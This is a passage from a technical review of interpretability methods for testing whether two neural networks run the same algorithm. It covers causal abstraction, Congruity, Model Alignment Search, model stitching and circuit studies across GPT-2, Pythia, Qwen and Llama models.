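where $\oplus$ is XOR. In the old description, we can set $x_1$ to 0 and leave $x_2$ alone. In the new one, the same operation copies the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so it no longer sets anything to a fixed value. Reading $x_1$ now takes both coordinates as well. The map that turned $M^*$ into $M$ mixed two variables in just this way, which gives some support to the intuition that $M^*$ was doing something else. The support is limited, because the guarantee concerns all abstractions at once. A map that mixes blocks must break at least one abstraction, but it may preserve the one we care about.

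Unlike most of the replies, this one directly concerns the relation between two networks. If a map that respects the blocks turns one network's rules into the other's, the two networks share every high-level model built on those blocks. We then don't have to base the verdict on a single $H$ that might have fitted anyway.

Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained one as a reference and ten others independently, on artificial data generated from two concepts and some irrelevant variation. They kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. They then changed one concept in the reference network by editing that concept's block, translated the edit into each of the four with a simple map fitted block by block, and compared the output with what the data generator would have produced. The normalised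 error was at most 0.012, against about 0.007 in the reference network and 0.008 when the four reconstructed unedited data.

The conditions were favourable because the design of the autoencoders matched the way the researchers had generated the data, and the researchers used the true values of the concepts to identify each block. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the high-level model are given. To compare two language models, researchers would first have to find the blocks in each network, which would require some restriction on the maps.

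## Experiments that compare two networks directly

Before testing two networks against a high-level model, someone has to write the model, which may be the hardest step for a complicated behaviour such as lying. Two recent methods avoid most of this work by comparing the networks with each other. Congruity, which Sun and Toneva introduced in the same paper as the permutation-checking networks, makes altered copies of both networks and measures how easily we can tell one network's copies from the other's. Model Alignment Search (MAS) moves activations from one running network into the other.

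### Comparing activations by correlation

An older approach is to give both networks the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this by comparing pairs of inputs rather than individual units, because the networks may have different numbers of units in a different order. It measures how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if, for example, each network gives similar activations for 3 and 4 but very different ones for 3 and 9.

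Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is similar. It puts the similarity of every pair of inputs in a table, $C_1$ for one network and $C_2$ for the other, and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(C_1, C_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(C_1, C_1)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(C_2, C_2)}}$$

HSIC centres the two tables around zero, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and scales the sum by a constant. A CKA of 1 means the centred tables are proportional.

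Neither measure intervenes on anything, so both can miss a difference in how networks use their activations. Suppose two networks add three numbers, and each has a layer with the same four units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) = (x + y,\; z,\; x,\; y + z)$$

Network A outputs $h_1 + h_2$, and network B outputs $h_3 + h_4$. Their activations in this layer are identical for every input, so RSA and CKA both give a perfect score. But if we take $h_1$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) and put it into a run on (1, 2, 3), A's output changes to 12 while B's stays at 6, because B doesn't use $h_1$.

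*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of comparisons between neural networks and brains. RSA and CKA measure what a population of neurons does collectively but not how it is organised to do it. The paper recommends measuring both.

A network may be unable to use another network's activations even after they are translated to closely resemble its own. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map to translate activations from a 160-million-parameter language model into those of a 410-million-parameter model from the same family. The translations pointed in almost the same direction as the real activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But when Zhang and Xin replaced one layer's activations in the larger model with the translations,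 the share of its responses that contained the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.25%. Correcting the size of the translated activations raised the share only to 0.76%. Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, so the replacement procedure didn't cause the drop. The larger model's poor initial performance made improvements hard to detect, but the drop was still clear.

### How Congruity works

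Sun and Toneva start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is a high-level model at a chosen level of detail. The two algorithms that both fitted the XOR network aren't necessarily equivalent, because another network may implement only one of them.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Congruity works with samples.

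1. In each network, find the components that have no effect on its behaviour in the task.
2. Alter some of these components to make variants of the network. The variants should have the same interpretation as the original, because everything that matters is unchanged.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their activations. The distance between two variants is the error that remains when the best linear map predicts one's activations from the other's, in whichever direction is worse.
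4. Take a variant of the first network and check whether it is at least as close to another variant of the first network as to a variant of the second. Then do the same starting from the second network.
5. Repeat this many times. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of checks, for the first and second network, in which the variant from the same network was at least as close.

The score is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

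If both networks' variants come from the same set of implementations, a variant is equally likely to be closer to a variant of its own network or to one of the other network. Then $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both one half, and Congruity is 1. If each network's variants are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 1, and Congruity is 0.

The method can separate the two adding networks because it makes variants of each. In A, $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect nothing, so we can overwrite them with values from other inputs. Every variant of A still holds $x + y$ and $z$, which a linear map can carry over exactly from one variant to another. The variants of B instead hold $x$ and $y + z$, which $x + y$ and $z$ only partly determine. Variants of the same network are therefore closer to each other than to variants of the other network, and Congruity is close to 0.

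However, the formula can give a perfect score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, while the second's differ from each other in many unrelated ways. The second network's variants might each be at a distance of 1 from the first network's cluster, but 1.4 from one another. Then $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0, so Congruity is $1 - |1 + 0 - 1| = 1$. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the problem.

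### Calibration on known algorithms

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for detecting permutations of ten numbers. Four sort the list and then apply different tests. For example, one checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. As they describe it, the test of differences would also accept a list of ten 7s. The other two look for repeated numbers without sorting. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

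They wrote each procedure in RASP, a programming language whose programs compile into transformers. They then trained 100 new networks to implement each procedure, using interchange interventions during training to keep the networks faithful to it. The networks had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting procedures and the other two. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal, a score of 0.43 means that variants of the same procedure were closer in about 79% of checks, and 0.01 means they were closer in 99.5%. The 0.43 average may include each procedure's comparison with itself. If it does, and those scores were close to 1, the average between different sorting procedures was closer to 0.24. Either way, the scores separated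 sorting from counting, even though the networks varied greatly in size and shape.

This is good evidence, but the conditions were easier than they would be for a language model. Sun and Toneva knew the procedures and could train new networks to implement them, so their samples covered a wide range of implementations. For GPT-2 and Pythia models, they instead altered attention heads (the components that move information between words) outside the known circuit. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with the names swapped.

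Variants made this way are copies of one network with a few parts changed, so they may closely resemble the original. Two independently trained networks could then get a low score despite running the same algorithm, because each network's variants would share features unrelated to the algorithm. The permutation experiment doesn't test for this problem, since its variants were separately trained networks.

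Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next piece of text and labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The score was 0.48 across all predictions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which plausibly depend on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. These differences make sense, but the overall score is hard to interpret. It is higher than the average among four procedures that all begin by sorting, yet the two language tasks clearly don't have more in common than those procedures do. So scores from different experiments are probably not comparable.

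### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva define the distance between two interpretations by comparing their sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, they find the nearest one in the other set, and they take the largest of these gaps as the distance. They then prove three results that connect this distance to the similarity of activations.

The first result is an upper bound on how far apart two networks' interpretations can be. The bound is low when the networks have similar activations and neither interpretation allows widely varying implementations. A model with only an input and an output allows enormous variation, so the bound is almost uninformative for that model.

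The result requires that the networks' outputs be similar and that a small change in a circuit cause only a proportionately small change in its activations. The measure of distance between implementations must depend only on features that we can nearly recover from the activations. The first network's architecture must also allow some implementation of the second interpretation in which each layer's activations are close to a linear function of the output and the output is close to a linear function of each layer's activations.

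That simplicity condition is demanding. The hidden layer of the equality network records whether the first pair matches, which nobody could work out from a final "yes" or "no". The theorem allows an error term for such cases, but a large error makes the bound loose. If the error is small, two networks with similar outputs must have similar activations whatever algorithms they run. Sun and Toneva prove this themselves, as a lemma:

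$$d_{\text{repr}} \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' activations, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the errors in the simplicity condition, and $\Delta$ limits the difference between the outputs.

The lemma undermines their second result, which is meant to show that dissimilar activations imply different interpretations. It states that the distance $\varepsilon$ between the interpretations satisfies

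$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the activations. By the lemma, the top of the fraction is never positive. The theorem therefore says only that a distance is at least some number no greater than zero, which is true of every distance.

The third result concerns how often one network's implementations are closer to each other than to the other network's. As printed, it includes a margin that we can make as large as we like. With a large enough margin, the result implies that they are always closer, even when the two sets of implementations are identical and the true figure is one half. The proof works if the two sets are further apart than the first set is wide, but we would expect Congruity to detect such a difference anyway. The calibration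 therefore supports the method better than the theorems do.

Sun and Toneva's argument for fixing a level of detail doesn't depend on these bounds. If a match at *some* level were enough, any two networks with the same outputs would be equivalent, because both would match the model with only an input and an output. Two further constructions give the same result. A larger network could run both networks side by side and average their answers, and both would be abstractions of it. And if each network has a spare component that affects nothing, an unrestricted map can place the rest of one network in the other's spare component.

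In Congruity, the alterations determine the level of detail at which networks are compared. If we change only components that affect nothing, the variants preserve fine details of the procedure. If we also replace one sorting routine with another, they preserve only the coarser procedure of sorting and then checking. A high score therefore means little unless researchers say which alterations they allowed.

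### Model stitching and its false positives

MAS grew out of a different line of work, in which researchers join two networks. Model stitching runs the first few layers of one network, passes the activations through a map, usually a linear one, and feeds the result into the later layers of the other network. Researchers train only this map. When the combined network is as accurate as the one that supplied the later layers, they have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

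Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion is unreliable. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to name the colour of plain patches with no digits. They then stitched the start of the colour network to the end of the digit network, using a map trained on coloured patches, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate wherever they joined the two, while the digit network alone was 99% accurate on digits.

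Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with random data. They made ten random vectors, one per digit, and 6,000 noisy copies of each, then trained a map from these copies to the internal states of a digit-recognising network. The rest of that network could then classify the copies too. The map only has to send each of the ten clusters to some state that produces the right answer, so the clusters don't have to come from a network. They add that failure is also inconclusive, because training may not have found a good map.

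Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, made the test stricter by training the map on artificial images. They made each one by adjusting random noise until the first network's activations nearly matched those for a training image. They used the second network's own responses to the artificial images as the training targets, then tested the combined network on ordinary images. If the second network relies on features that the artificial images lack, the map can learn little from those responses.

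In one experiment, the first network had learned to classify photographs by a coloured pixel that revealed the correct class, and the second had learned from ordinary photographs. Under standard stitching, the two scored as highly similar in the later layers, but under the stricter version, agreement quickly fell to chance. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check such scores against. Their experiments cover only image classifiers.

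### Exchanging activations in both directions

MAS extends the interchange intervention to two networks. Let $h_b$ be the first network's activations on the base input, and $h_s$ the second network's activations on the source input. The first network continues its run with

$$h_{\text{new}} = R_1^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R_1 h_b + D\,R_2 h_s\big]$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are trained rotations, one per network, which may also scale all the activations by a single number. $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, while $I - D$ does the opposite. If both activations come from the same network, this is the swap used in DAS. If the layers have different sizes, the method adds or drops coordinates.

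For example, suppose two networks are counting symbols. The first stores the count $c$ and another quantity $t$ as $(c, t)$, and the second stores them as $(t, -c)$. $R_1$ can leave the first network's activations unchanged, and $R_2$ can rotate the second's by 90 degrees to give $(c, t)$. If the first network's state is (5, 1) and the second's is (0, −3), rotating the second gives (3, 0). Replacing the 5 in the first network's state with this 3 gives (3, 1). The first network should then continue as if it had counted three symbols, with $t$ unchanged.

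MAS trains the rotations on swaps from the first network to the second, from the second to the first, and within each network, and reports IIA for the worst direction. It tests both directions because a one-way map can compute something that the source network never computed. For example, if one network stores each symbol it has seen in a separate unit and never counts them, a linear map could add up the units and supply the count to a second network that uses one. The reverse is much harder because a linear map can't generally turn a count back into a list. The swaps within each network help separate the activations that affect behaviour from those that don't.

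MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching when comparing more than two networks. Stitching needs a separate map for each ordered pair, so comparing ten networks in both directions takes 90 maps, while MAS needs ten rotations. However, researchers have so far used MAS only to compare two networks at a time.

### Results on counting tasks

The main experiments used networks that read up to 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Some were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and store all their information about earlier symbols in a single row of activations. Others were two-layer transformers, which can access all the earlier symbols directly.

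Exchanging states between GRUs trained from different random starting points was successful. Exchanging their embeddings, the activations that first encode each symbol, also worked well, but the embeddings had a low RSA score. The low score was partly an artefact of correlating ranks, because an ordinary correlation of the same data was close to its maximum.

Swapping hidden states between GRUs and transformers worked poorly, even though the states were fairly similar by RSA and CKA. Earlier work found the reason, which is that the transformers recompute the count from the sequence at each step instead of carrying it forward. Replacing the activations at one step therefore has little lasting effect.

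This seems to be a real difference between the algorithms, at least in how they update the count, but the result also depends on where the swap happens. A variant of MAS replaces the activations at every step up to a chosen point. It is better suited to networks that keep reading from earlier steps, so two networks that fail the single-step test could still pass this one.

Stitching was much less selective. Between GRUs, it worked almost perfectly even when the map had rank 2 and so could pass on only two dimensions of information. DAS and MAS needed about four of the 128 dimensions. Stitching replaces the receiving network's whole state, so it needs only one workable state for each behaviour, whereas MAS has to insert the relevant part and leave the rest in place.

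Other experiments compared GRUs trained on different tasks. One task required rounding the count to the nearest multiple of 3, and another required finding its remainder after division by 4. DAS found a single number variable in each kind of network, but numbers transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks.

Two networks can fail MAS because they store numbers in different formats. Suppose one network stores the number $n$ as $n$ and another stores it as $n^2$. DAS works in both, because a swap within one network never has to convert between formats. In MAS, a 3 from the first network has to become a 9 in the second, and a 4 has to become a 16, but no single scaling factor does both. MAS therefore requires the two networks to store the variable in nearly the same way, in addition to sharing a high-level model.

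The method can compare individual variables even when the tasks have little in common. One set of GRUs learned to follow sums such as "4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18", after reading how many operations there would be. The number of operations left transferred well to and from the count in the counting networks. The running total transferred less well, even when its values were limited to the same range of 1 to 10. These networks may therefore represent numbers differently for counting and for arithmetic.

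Another variant is designed for systems that researchers can record but not alter, such as brains. It trains the rotation to produce activations that match recorded ones with the desired value. In a simulation with two GRUs, one of which was treated as inaccessible, this variant transferred behaviour into that network better than stitching did.

### A test on toxic and non-toxic language models

The most practical experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three copies received further training on toxic text and three on non-toxic text. MAS then compared the copies in pairs. After a swap, the receiving model had to predict the text that the source model had written.

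Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. The non-toxic models showed no significant difference of this kind. A known toxic model might therefore help identify another one, but a known non-toxic model would be a less useful reference.

The result is weak evidence that the toxic models share an algorithm for being toxic. All the copies began with the same weights and architecture, so a comparison between models of different sizes would be much harder. Three runs of each kind is also a small sample. The swaps transferred all the information relevant to behaviour rather than a specific variable, such as whether the model intends an insult. After each swap, the receiving model also read the source model's text as it went along, which would let it predict many words without the swap. If toxic text is more repetitive, pairs of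 toxic models could score higher for that reason alone.

### What a pass or a fail shows

To use Congruity, researchers must know which components don't matter for the task, but they don't have to name any variable or predict the result of any swap. MAS requires them to choose matching places in the two networks and say what the receiving network should do after each swap.

When MAS transfers everything relevant to behaviour, that prediction is easy to make, because the receiving network should behave as the source network would have. But a pass may then be very weak evidence that the networks run the same algorithm. The adding networks A and B would pass, since both use the four units only to compute the total, and exchanging totals works in every direction. Congruity would distinguish them. A pass is stronger evidence when the swap comes early in a long task. A counting network's state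 after five symbols has to support everything it does later, so two networks with interchangeable states probably have more in common than their answers.

Passing with a named variable is stronger evidence. The swaps within each network then test that network against a high-level model containing the variable, as DAS does, and the swaps between networks test whether their stored values are interchangeable. If two lying models passed with a variable for what the listener believes, this would support the claim that both use that belief to choose a statement. Someone would still have to name the variable and work out how changing it should affect the answer, but wouldn't need to describe the rest of the algorithm.

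If MAS fails on a variable that DAS finds in both networks, the networks probably encode it in different formats and may still run the same algorithm at that level of description. If DAS finds the variable in only one network, the evidence that their algorithms differ is stronger, though DAS may have missed the variable in the other. A low Congruity score is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which step differs, or whether the algorithms differ at all.

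Swapping activations between networks can also produce behaviour that neither network shows alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between language models and their fine-tuned versions. In one pair, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the original at layer 12 lowered the original's score on a test with textbook summaries to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. Grant and colleagues compared the unnatural states within a single network with the variation between natural samples. The same check would be useful for swaps between networks, where the inserted activations come from a system that the receiving network was not trained with.

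## Evidence from language models of different sizes

Most comparisons of small and large language models use simpler methods than Congruity or MAS. Researchers work out how each model does one narrow task, then check whether the models do it the same way, though they differ on what counts as "the same". Some look for the same components, such as particular attention heads, which is possible only within one network or between networks with the same layout. Some look for components with the same functional role, even if they are in different places. Others check whether the same intervention has the same effect. This last test is the closest to the causal abstraction criterion, which also requires a high-level model that predicts each effect.

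### The indirect-object task and its circuit

Much of this work uses indirect object identification, the two-name task from the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments above. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 Small does this. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that Pythia models do it in three similar steps.

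1. Some attention heads detect that a name has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of a word and what followed it, also contribute.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pass on which name is repeated and where it is, so that later heads attend to it less.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads lower the scores of names that have already appeared, above all the one that appeared twice.

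The high-level model that Sutter and colleagues used for this task has one variable, which records which of the two names is repeated. Suppose the base is the sentence about John and Mary, where the first name is repeated, and the source is "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the second name is repeated. If we set the variable to its value on the source, the base's second name, Mary, counts as the repeated one, and the output should be "John". Neither sentence alone gives that answer, so this would be a good test of the S-inhibition heads.

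### The same roles in different heads

Tigges and colleagues instead tested each step by replacing the outputs of the heads with the expected role with outputs from a sentence that has the opposite answer, letting the change affect only the next step. They divided the effect on the model's preference for the right name by the effect of doing the same to every head that could influence that step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

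The models in the Pythia family have the same basic design and training data but different sizes. The finding of a shared algorithm covers those from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model can't do the task, and the researchers left the two largest models out of the circuit analysis because of the computation required. Even within that range, the 160-million-parameter model differed from the others in having no duplicate-token heads in its circuit.

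Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after training on about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed roughly stable. If running the same algorithm required using the same components, the model would have changed its algorithm, even though it still carried out the same three steps.

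Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on each of four tasks, and found correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 between the number of components and model size. The larger models had more heads doing the same job, and didn't seem to divide the work more finely.

This is good evidence for the same functional roles, but it doesn't meet the causal abstraction criterion. If a step scores 50%, half of the effect comes from heads whose role nobody has identified, and two models could differ in those heads. The scores also measure how much the right answer weakens, not whether each swap produces the name that a high-level model predicts. The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model come closer to meeting the criterion, though their flexible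 maps also fitted untrained Pythia models.

### Congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva used the same task to test Congruity, which measures how hard it is to tell one network's altered copies from another's. They made ten altered copies of each GPT-2 and Pythia model and compared activations on 200 sentences. The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern because earlier studies reported one circuit in the small and medium GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

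Congruity concludes that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B. This seems too strong, because the larger model has duplicate-token heads that the smaller one lacks, and an analysis of the smaller model would miss them. The two may still be equivalent at a coarser level that ignores how a model detects the repetition, but Congruity doesn't specify the level at which they match.

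Two pairs of models did not fit the pattern. Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the name-mover heads in these models may have similar activations. If that is right, similarity in one step can raise the score for the whole algorithm.

The low score between families is also hard to interpret. Both circuits use many of the same types of head, and the clearest difference that Tigges and colleagues describe is that copy suppression heads help in Pythia but hurt in GPT-2. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, so they may have similar activations for reasons unrelated to names. To rule this out, we would need a low score between two models from one family that are known to do a task differently.

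Other evidence suggests that differences between model families may matter more when a task combines several steps. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for such tasks differed across architectures in models with about a billion parameters. If this is also true of models with 70 billion or more parameters, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. The paper suggests looking for regularities shared by a class of models instead of trying to transfer specific circuits.

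### One account of in-context learning in three models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compares models from three developers: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model then has to label a new sentence. It can't have memorised the answer, because the labels have no meaning outside the prompt.

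According to their account, the models solve the task by looking up the answer in a memory that they build from the prompt.

1. At each label, "writer" heads in the middle layers store the class of the sentence before it, next to the identity of the label.
2. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads in the upper layers find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them.
3. A "gate" signal turns the readers on if any label has appeared more than once. Otherwise they attend mostly to the start of the prompt, and the model favours no label.
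4. "Brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

They tested the memory by exchanging parts of it between prompts. In an attention head, one set of numbers, called keys, determines where the head attends, and another, called values, determines what it copies. If the account is right, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt should affect the output through the values, and replacing a complaint with a compliment should affect it through the keys. They measured each effect as a change in the natural logarithm of the odds between the two labels. The unit is the nat, and a change of 2 nats multiplies the odds by about seven.

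In Qwen, the results separated the two parts of the memory, the keys and the values, well. When the labels were exchanged, inserting the values for the eight most selective readers moved the preference 2.16 nats towards the other label, while inserting the keys moved it 0.56 nats in the wrong direction. When one sentence was changed instead, inserting the keys moved the preference 0.55 nats in the predicted direction, while inserting the values moved it 0.10 nats in the wrong direction. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length had almost no effect.

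Gao and Gao stated that models can differ in which heads do each job, how many heads there are, which layers they are in, and how strong the gate is. They would count the account as false if another model did the task without the basic features of the lookup. They count a causal link as replicated if the same intervention has an effect of any size in the same direction, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and a matched control has no clear effect.

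By this rule, the main parts of the account replicated in all three models, but the models still differed considerably. When no label was repeated, Llama gave a label anyway on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen, so Llama's gate is much weaker. Qwen relies heavily on two heads to identify the new sentence's class, while the other two models spread this task across many heads. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels shifted the gate signal as expected in all three models, but only Qwen's answers changed as the account predicts. The researchers did not run every test in every model. For example, they did not test whether Llama's gate works by drawing the readers' attention away from the start of the prompt, although they expect this in any model with a gate.

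The rule also accepts effects of very different sizes. Changing one sentence shifted the odds between the labels about 18-fold in Qwen but only 1.3-fold in Llama, though the two models were tested on different numbers of prompts. Both effects have the right sign, but a 1.3-fold change would rarely alter an answer. Under IIA, a swap would succeed only if the model then gave the label that the lookup predicts. Gao and Gao could apply that test, since their algorithm makes a prediction for each swap, but they report average shifts in preference instead. Of the studies here that compare different models, theirs is the closest to causal abstraction, but it shows that the effects agree in direction, not that the models share a high-level model with a known accuracy.

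### What changes with size

Gao and Gao also looked for the same parts in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They were interested in an earlier finding that large models follow misleading labels better than small ones. Suppose every example sentence about animals is labeled "food" and every one about food is labeled "animal". A model that follows the examples will label a new sentence about animals "food", while one that relies on what the words mean will label it "animal".

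They separated these two influences by running each prompt with the natural labels and with the labels exchanged. Let $E$ be the strength of the examples and $W$ the strength of the words' usual meaning. The preference for the label that fits the examples is then

$$\text{natural labels: } E + W, \qquad \text{exchanged labels: } E - W$$

| Parameters | $E$ (nats) | $W$ (nats) | Preference with exchanged labels |
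|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows more. When the labels are exchanged, the smallest model has no real preference, while the largest clearly follows the examples. Gao and Gao argue that the smallest model already has all the parts and that only their relative strength changes, though the answers alone might suggest that the larger model had acquired a new mechanism.

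Their evidence for this is weaker than for the three-model comparison. At each size, they removed heads one at a time, and counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the preference for the right answer and as a brake if removing it raised it. Almost any model that does the task will have some heads of both kinds, whatever its algorithm. The gate finding is more specific. Adding the gate signal by hand strengthened the right answer in all four models, though the 4-billion-parameter model needed twice as much of the signal to show a clear effect. They didn't repeat the separate tests of keys and values at every size.

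A small model doesn't always have the parts, however. OLMo-2 1B, which has more parameters than the smallest Qwen model, never learned the task in 4 trillion tokens of training, whereas OLMo-2 7B learned it by 630 billion. Gao and Gao attribute the failure to the 1B model never developing readers. But across these training checkpoints, they measured the readers' step by whether the model preferred the right label on prompts without repeated labels. The absence of readers is therefore largely inferred from the failure and can't independently explain it.

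Training data can also determine whether a component appears. When Gao and Gao trained very small transformers on an artificial version of the task, the networks learned to look up labels but developed no gate to control when to do so. A gate appeared only when the training data made lookup unreliable on prompts without repeated labels, and then it appeared in all four networks that learned the task. Two networks can therefore both succeed at a task even if only one has a gate. We would miss this difference if we tested them only on prompts where lookup is the right procedure.

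### Why shared components are weak evidence

Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that comparing two circuits by counting the components they share can be misleading. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

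The choice of method for finding circuits affected the result more than the choice of task. With one standard method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, which is equivalent to two 50-component circuits sharing 36 components. The circuits that two methods found for the *same* task had an average overlap of only 0.23, or about 19 shared components out of 50.

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent, with mostly the same components mattering from one example to the next, but they weren't specific to their tasks. Under the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads that seemed to have general-purpose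 roles.

The pattern reversed for individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage to that task than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Whether two circuits count as the same can therefore depend on whether we compare large components or small ones. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies treated shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm, although some of those components may be necessary for every task. They compare circuits by how much their components overlap and how much damage removing those components does. They don't propose or test a high-level model, so their results don't directly address the causal abstraction criterion.

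Differences in components are equally poor evidence that the algorithms differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits, including three for each model and condition.

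Interchange interventions showed that internal states from rare and common tokens were interchangeable. The circuits for different frequency ranges looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections that appeared in only one range's circuit also helped with the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same conditions produced different circuits that did the same thing.

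A result like this could simply mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference, so the researchers tried them where they knew a difference existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, they first confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests then detected the difference. This makes the conclusion about Pythia much more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues come close to the criterion because they relied on intervention effects, but they compared inputs within each model. They did not test whether the 70-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models copy in the same way.

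### One model, different sums

Comparing two models assumes that each uses one procedure for the task, and that assumption may be wrong. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, asked whether Gemma-2-2b adds short and long numbers in the same way. They tested sums with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits, 64 types of problem in all. For each type, they ran the model on one sum, inserted a single attention head's output from a run on another sum, and measured how much this restored the other sum's answer.

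The addition problems fell into three broad groups, with head importance scores generally similar within a group and very different between groups. The first group had two numbers of equal length, the second had a one-digit number and a longer one, and the third had two numbers of different lengths, both longer than one digit. The most important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17 for the first group, but were spread through the network for the third. The researchers call the changes between groups algorithmic phase transitions, and suggest that they may help explain why the model adds long numbers badly.

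This could plausibly be a model switching procedures as problems get harder, but the evidence is preliminary. Sun and colleagues compared the importance of components and did not identify the algorithm in any group. The copying experiments show that one computation can produce different circuits. Gemma is also much less accurate on long numbers, which could change the importance scores even if it uses the same method. Length alone doesn't explain the groups, since the equal-length group includes both adding two four-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers.

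To meet the causal abstraction criterion, researchers would need a high-level model of addition, perhaps with variables for the carried digits, that predicts the results of swaps for one group and fails for another. Until they have one, it makes sense to compare two models on each type of problem separately. Otherwise a small and a large model could seem to use different algorithms only because the test included more problems of a type that they handle differently.

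### From narrow tasks to complex behaviour

These studies give some reason to expect that what we learn from a small model will help with a larger one. Functional roles recur across models of different sizes, sometimes from different developers, and may survive further training. Gao and Gao identified 189 attention heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B. When they kept only those heads at the end of the prompt in the version trained to follow instructions, 79% of the examples' influence remained.

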